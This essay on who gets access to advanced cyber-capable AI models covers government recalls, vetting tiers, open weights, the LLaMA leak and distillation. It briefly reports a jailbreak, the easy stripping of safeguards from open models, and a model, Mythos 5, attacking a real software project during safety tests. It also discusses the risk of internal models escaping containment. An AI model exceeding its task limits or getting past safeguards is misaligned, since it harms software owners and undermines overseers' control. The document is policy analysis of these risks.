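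The letter didn't describe the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests rather than only in particular circumstances. The method Anthropic saw consisted essentially of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if this justified a recall, no developer could release anything.

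Anthropic was defending its own product, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who used to run security at Facebook, largely agreed with it. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. In ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he says that "pretty much nobody" in the industry believed the order had a factual basis, and that it was about the dumbest thing the government could do if it wanted to beat China.

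Officials had some reason to worry. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon. Sacks thought there was "some truth" in the warning. A government that hears this from the developer can reasonably want to examine the next model before the public gets it. But that doesn't explain why the order used nationality as its test, since more is known about a foreign engineer Anthropic has hired than about an American subscriber nobody has checked.

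Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but that this order hadn't followed such a process.

### Twenty customers

OpenAI followed on 26 June, when it announced GPT-5.6 Sol and, at the administration's request, limited it to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI didn't name the customers, and it said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

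The same day, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed off, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports. Bringing back the more dangerous model first makes some sense as a rule about access, though it looks backwards judged only by what the models can do. Mythos went to a few known organisations, while Fable was open to anyone who signed up.

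Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." An executive order from earlier in June had set up a pre-release review of up to 30 days for the most advanced models. But the order called the review voluntary, and officials hadn't finished designing it.

The June limits were temporary. By August OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. The Fable models also returned to general use, and by December Fable 5.2 was the strongest model Anthropic sold to the public. Access to the Mythos models still required vetting.

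### The trusted partner list

The government kept its role in early access after the June limits ended. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, a decision AI companies had previously made. A White House official replied that the administration didn't approve releases by private companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's story. Both accounts could be accurate if officials were choosing the early users but leaving the launch to the company.

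Officials finished the review framework in August but hadn't published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) objected that the large companies had read the rules while most open-source developers hadn't. This lets the large companies design their tests to satisfy the rules, while newcomers have to guess at them. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be made public.

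A "trusted partner" programme let selected companies use the most advanced models before the public could. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but people outside the administration struggled to find out how the programme worked. Companies that weren't on the list could use a model after its public release, but a few weeks' wait could matter in cybersecurity, because someone else might use the model to find a hole in a company's software first.

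Even government testers may have to wait for access to new models. In late September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until US systems were secure, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had received GPT-5.4-Cyber in April and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Excluding the institute protects American software for a while, but it also means fewer people look for faults in a model before its release.

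### What Anthropic asks for now

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these arrangements with published rules. Its expanded *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, which all include the Mythos models but differ in how much safety filtering Anthropic relaxes.

| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
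| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows an ID and describes their security work. Red Team Access requires much more. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for example, must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, and supply a client reference or a censored copy of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government.

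No tier permits extortion, election interference or mass destruction of data. A firm that does security work for clients needs additional approval, which allows it to give them finished reports but not the model's raw output.

Anthropic generally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This creates a risk for honest users. A security team's conversations with Claude may describe holes in its own systems that it hasn't fixed yet, so a stored copy would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic exempts some organisations, and plans to let others keep the records in cloud storage they control.

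The members of Project Glasswing are moving into Specialized Access. If each of the roughly 200 members used its full allowance of 25 people, about 5,000 people could work with Mythos under its loosest filters. That is a tiny share of Anthropic's customers, but far more than the small supervised groups that the designers of AI boxes had in mind.

### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can also withhold a model from all customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, in August after safety tests showed that it had reached critical hacking abilities. But by the end of September, Astra was running the company's Dots agents.

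In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This did not rule out giving a new model to vetted customers first.

A few days earlier, Axios had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back.

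Anthropic's reply makes sense because limiting who can use a model doesn't limit what the model can reach. An internal model has few users, all employees, so misuse by outsiders largely disappears unless someone steals the weights. But employees use models to write code and run experiments, which may require wide access to the company's own computers. A model that tried to escape, or ignored the limits of its task, would be working close to the systems meant to contain it.

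Internal use also benefits only one company, which could use the model to improve its next one while outside researchers had no chance to examine either model. Giving outside testers access would partly address that objection, but defenders elsewhere would still have to protect themselves with weaker tools.

### What the vetted users found

By early June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. An attacker could combine them to get past one of the browser's protective layers. Google fixed the one that OpenAI describes in detail. OpenAI's staff also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges.

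Fixing flaws has gone more slowly than finding them. In June Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching flaws, and that it had started to shift its support to that work. In November Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers, so only about 4% were marked as fixed, though the ledger may be missing some fixes. A head start is much less useful if the flaws are still open when attackers get similar models, which Anthropic expected in June to happen within 6 to 12 months.

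It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from vetting. CyberScoop reports that customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, which ran on a model anyone could use. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reports that Codex Security contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of serious flaws, but that tool wasn't limited to the most heavily vetted users either. These figures show that AI helps defenders, but showing that restricted access helps them more than it helps attackers would require knowing what attackers would have done with the same models.

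There is less evidence on failures. OpenAI admitted to a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and told those users to reapply, but didn't say whether the problem had let in anyone who shouldn't have passed. One user wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that their access had disappeared a day after approval, with no explanation.

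Some bad applicants will get through any check. If one in a thousand of 200,000 applicants meant harm and the checks caught 95% of those, ten would still be approved. Hardware keys, monitoring and limits on use therefore matter as much as the initial check.

Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which is about as trustworthy as a user can be. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards bring risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises Daybreak customers to run them in a sandbox, away from the open internet, which matches the early advice to keep powerful AI offline.

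### Who gets left out

When Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, it took on a good deal of power over other companies' security. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers", and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for Mythos Preview. The first partners were mostly large. There is a fair argument for starting with large companies, since a flaw in Microsoft's or Apple's software can affect more people than a flaw in a small company's. But it also gives them an advantage over smaller competitors, who have to wait.

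A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI wrote that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria and automated identity checks, which would be fairer than choosing partners by hand and would give small firms a better chance. But its criteria still leave room for judgement. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a bank can demonstrate more easily than a student. Criminals can also study published criteria and work out how to meet them.

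Independent researchers have the most to complain about. They can't apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's two higher tiers, even though some of them find serious flaws. As of the end of November, Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's programme is also unavailable in some regions. Anthropic has partly answered these complaints. It admits individuals to Defense Access, which includes its Mythos models, and aims to decide on applications within two days.

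Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could hear appeals, and would have less reason to favour a developer's biggest customers. It would still have to decide how much to trust unknown applicants who give plausible reasons for wanting access.

None of these gatekeepers controls access to a model whose weights are public. In August, the White House planned to exempt lower-cost "open" models from its voluntary review, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

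## Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can decide what the model connects to and who may use it, the two decisions that the early advice covered. The developer sees none of the requests, has no accounts to close and can't recall the copies.

Most safeguards stop working once people can download a model. Companies run filters on their own computers, so the filters don't come with the download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, notes that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Limits on outgoing data can't contain a model that is already on thousands of strangers' computers. Nobody can switch off every copy, because each holder controls only their own.

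### LLaMA's first week

The clearest test of giving weights only to vetted people began on 24 February 2023, when Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* offered a new language model to academics and to researchers in government, civil society and industry. Meta decided on applications case by case, and its licence prohibited commercial use. It wanted more researchers to study problems such as bias and false statements in large models, which few could afford to train and run. The people Meta approved received the weights themselves, unlike the developers OpenAI had approved to use GPT-3.

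On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to LLaMA, someone posted the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The post was a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users were soon running the largest version on a single Nvidia chip and a smaller one on a MacBook. Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but it stood by its approach, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

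Vetting works much less well for weights than for an API, because one dishonest recipient can pass the weights to everyone, while a dishonest API customer can misuse only their own access. If each of 1,000 approved researchers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. With 5,000 researchers, it would be over 99%.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a sandbox instead. They thought Meta should have expected the leak. But the misuse they could cite was fairly minor, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. The leak is strong evidence that vetting couldn't contain the weights, but there is much less evidence that it did serious harm.

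Meta responded by dropping the vetting. On 18 July it released Llama 2, with weights free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model and believed openness was safer, because many people could test a model and find its problems. OpenAI had also released GPT-2's weights, but in stages. Meta has not released the weights of every model since. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's Muse agent, as available only through an API.

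### How far behind they are

In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The strongest American one was Amazon's Ergo. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them with closed models on an index designed to track progress over time. For each open model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score.

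Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open model had come out. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December. These gaps don't show a steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

Epoch AI used a different method and found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model released by then and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model wasn't clearly better. The average rose to six months if the open model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI warns that both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers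 work harder to score well on public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves.

The gap in hacking ability between downloadable and closed models matters most for the programmes that vet users. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. It was nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

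### What a few months can buy

A developer that restricts a closed model gains, at most, the time until an open model matches it. Suppose a company decides on 1 January not to sell a model with new hacking abilities. If open models trail by four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities between the start of May and the start of August. If the company starts selling its model with weak filters at the start of March, it will have gained only two months.

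Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders on 7 April 2026. By 17 September, anyone could download the weights of GLM-5.3, which a US government testing centre had called the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Anthropic's own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai had also started with vetted users, giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

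Five months is useful, but defenders have a lot to do in that time. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and programmers would have had to fix more than 90 a day to finish by mid-September. The fixes must also reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet shipped, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

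As long as closed developers stay ahead and keep giving defenders access to each new model first, those defenders will have better tools than anyone relying on open models. But the tools that attackers can download will keep improving too.

### Learning from another model's answers

An API can also pass on a model's abilities without anyone stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher:

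1. The developer collects a large set of questions and sends them to the teacher, often through its public API.
2. It stores the answers, including any worked solutions or computer code.
3. It trains the student to give similar answers to the same questions.

Companies routinely make cheaper versions of their own models by training them on the originals' outputs, and the same method can work with a competitor's model. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford trained the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples they had generated with one of OpenAI's models. The examples cost less than $500, and the resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions far better than LLaMA did.

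The Republican chairs of two US House committees presented more recent evidence in a report published on 20 November 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models. The chairs conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice.

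Distillation is hard to block because the data leaves as ordinary answers. For a service that gives a billion answers a day, a million answers is a thousandth of one day's output, and 10,000 accounts could collect them with 100 answers each. Checking customers' identities makes it harder to obtain that many accounts, and withholding a model altogether removes nearly all the opportunity to distill it. Tegmark's rule against a public API would also make distillation harder.

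It is much less clear how much of the small gap distillation explains. Z.ai couldn't simply have bought answers from Mythos Preview, which was never on general sale, yet it had a comparable model within about five months. But it could have bought answers from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. AISI found that GPT-5.5 had made a similarly large jump in hacking ability. Chinese developers also do their own research, so better enforcement might widen the gap without making it very large.

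### Chinese models in American companies

The chairs focused mainly on American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) in The Record, were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one could take six months.

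Three companies are too few to show how common this is across the economy, and the chairs say much of the use is hard to track. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so neither would appear in sales figures. A company can download a model once, modify it, rename it and build it into a product without telling its customers where it came from. Nobody then vets the users, and even the model's developer may not know who they are.

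The chairs compare this to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which later proved slow and expensive to remove. But they acknowledge that running the models on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. They also want the United States to build competitive downloadable models of its own, rather than have American companies give up such models.

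### What open weights are good for

Businesses choose these models mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model did not get as far. Competition from these models also keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged this benefit even while criticising Meta.

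Open weights are also more dependable. When Anthropic switched off its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 to comply with a government order, its customers immediately lost access to them. A shutdown like this would not have affected a company running its own copy of an open model.

Publishing a model's weights gives up all control over who uses it, contrary to the early advice, but it also lets careful users follow the advice to keep the model offline. A hospital can run an open model on an air-gapped computer and be sure that no patient's record reaches the developer. It could never be sure of that with a model that runs on someone else's servers. Running the model offline solves Lampson's old problem of a program that reports back to its owner.

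Researchers benefit from downloadable models because some safety work requires direct access to the weights. The AISI team that studies the inner workings of models relies on this access. An API shows outsiders a model's answers but not the calculations behind them, and the developer can withdraw access from a critic.

Whether open models help defenders is more contested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Defenders with their own copy of a model also don't have to wait for a vetting decision. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, thinks the argument for defence is overstated because attackers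 adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

The House report says that an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days of one another in the autumn of 2026, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool that ran on an open DeepSeek model. This doesn't establish how much the model helped, or whether the attacker would have failed without it. The report also says that removing a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing, which a criminal group could easily afford.

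Meta's claim that openness is safer is more convincing for accidental faults than for misuse. When outsiders find a flaw in ordinary open-source software, its maintainers can fix it and honest users install the fix. A developer can also publish a safer version of a model, but a criminal who prefers the old one will keep using it. The case for publishing is therefore strong for a customer-service model and much weaker for one that can hack into banks.

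A developer that wants most of the benefits could delay publication until defenders have used the model, as Z.ai did for a few weeks, or leave dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. Filtering would be difficult for hacking, because finding and fixing software flaws requires most of the knowledge needed to exploit them.
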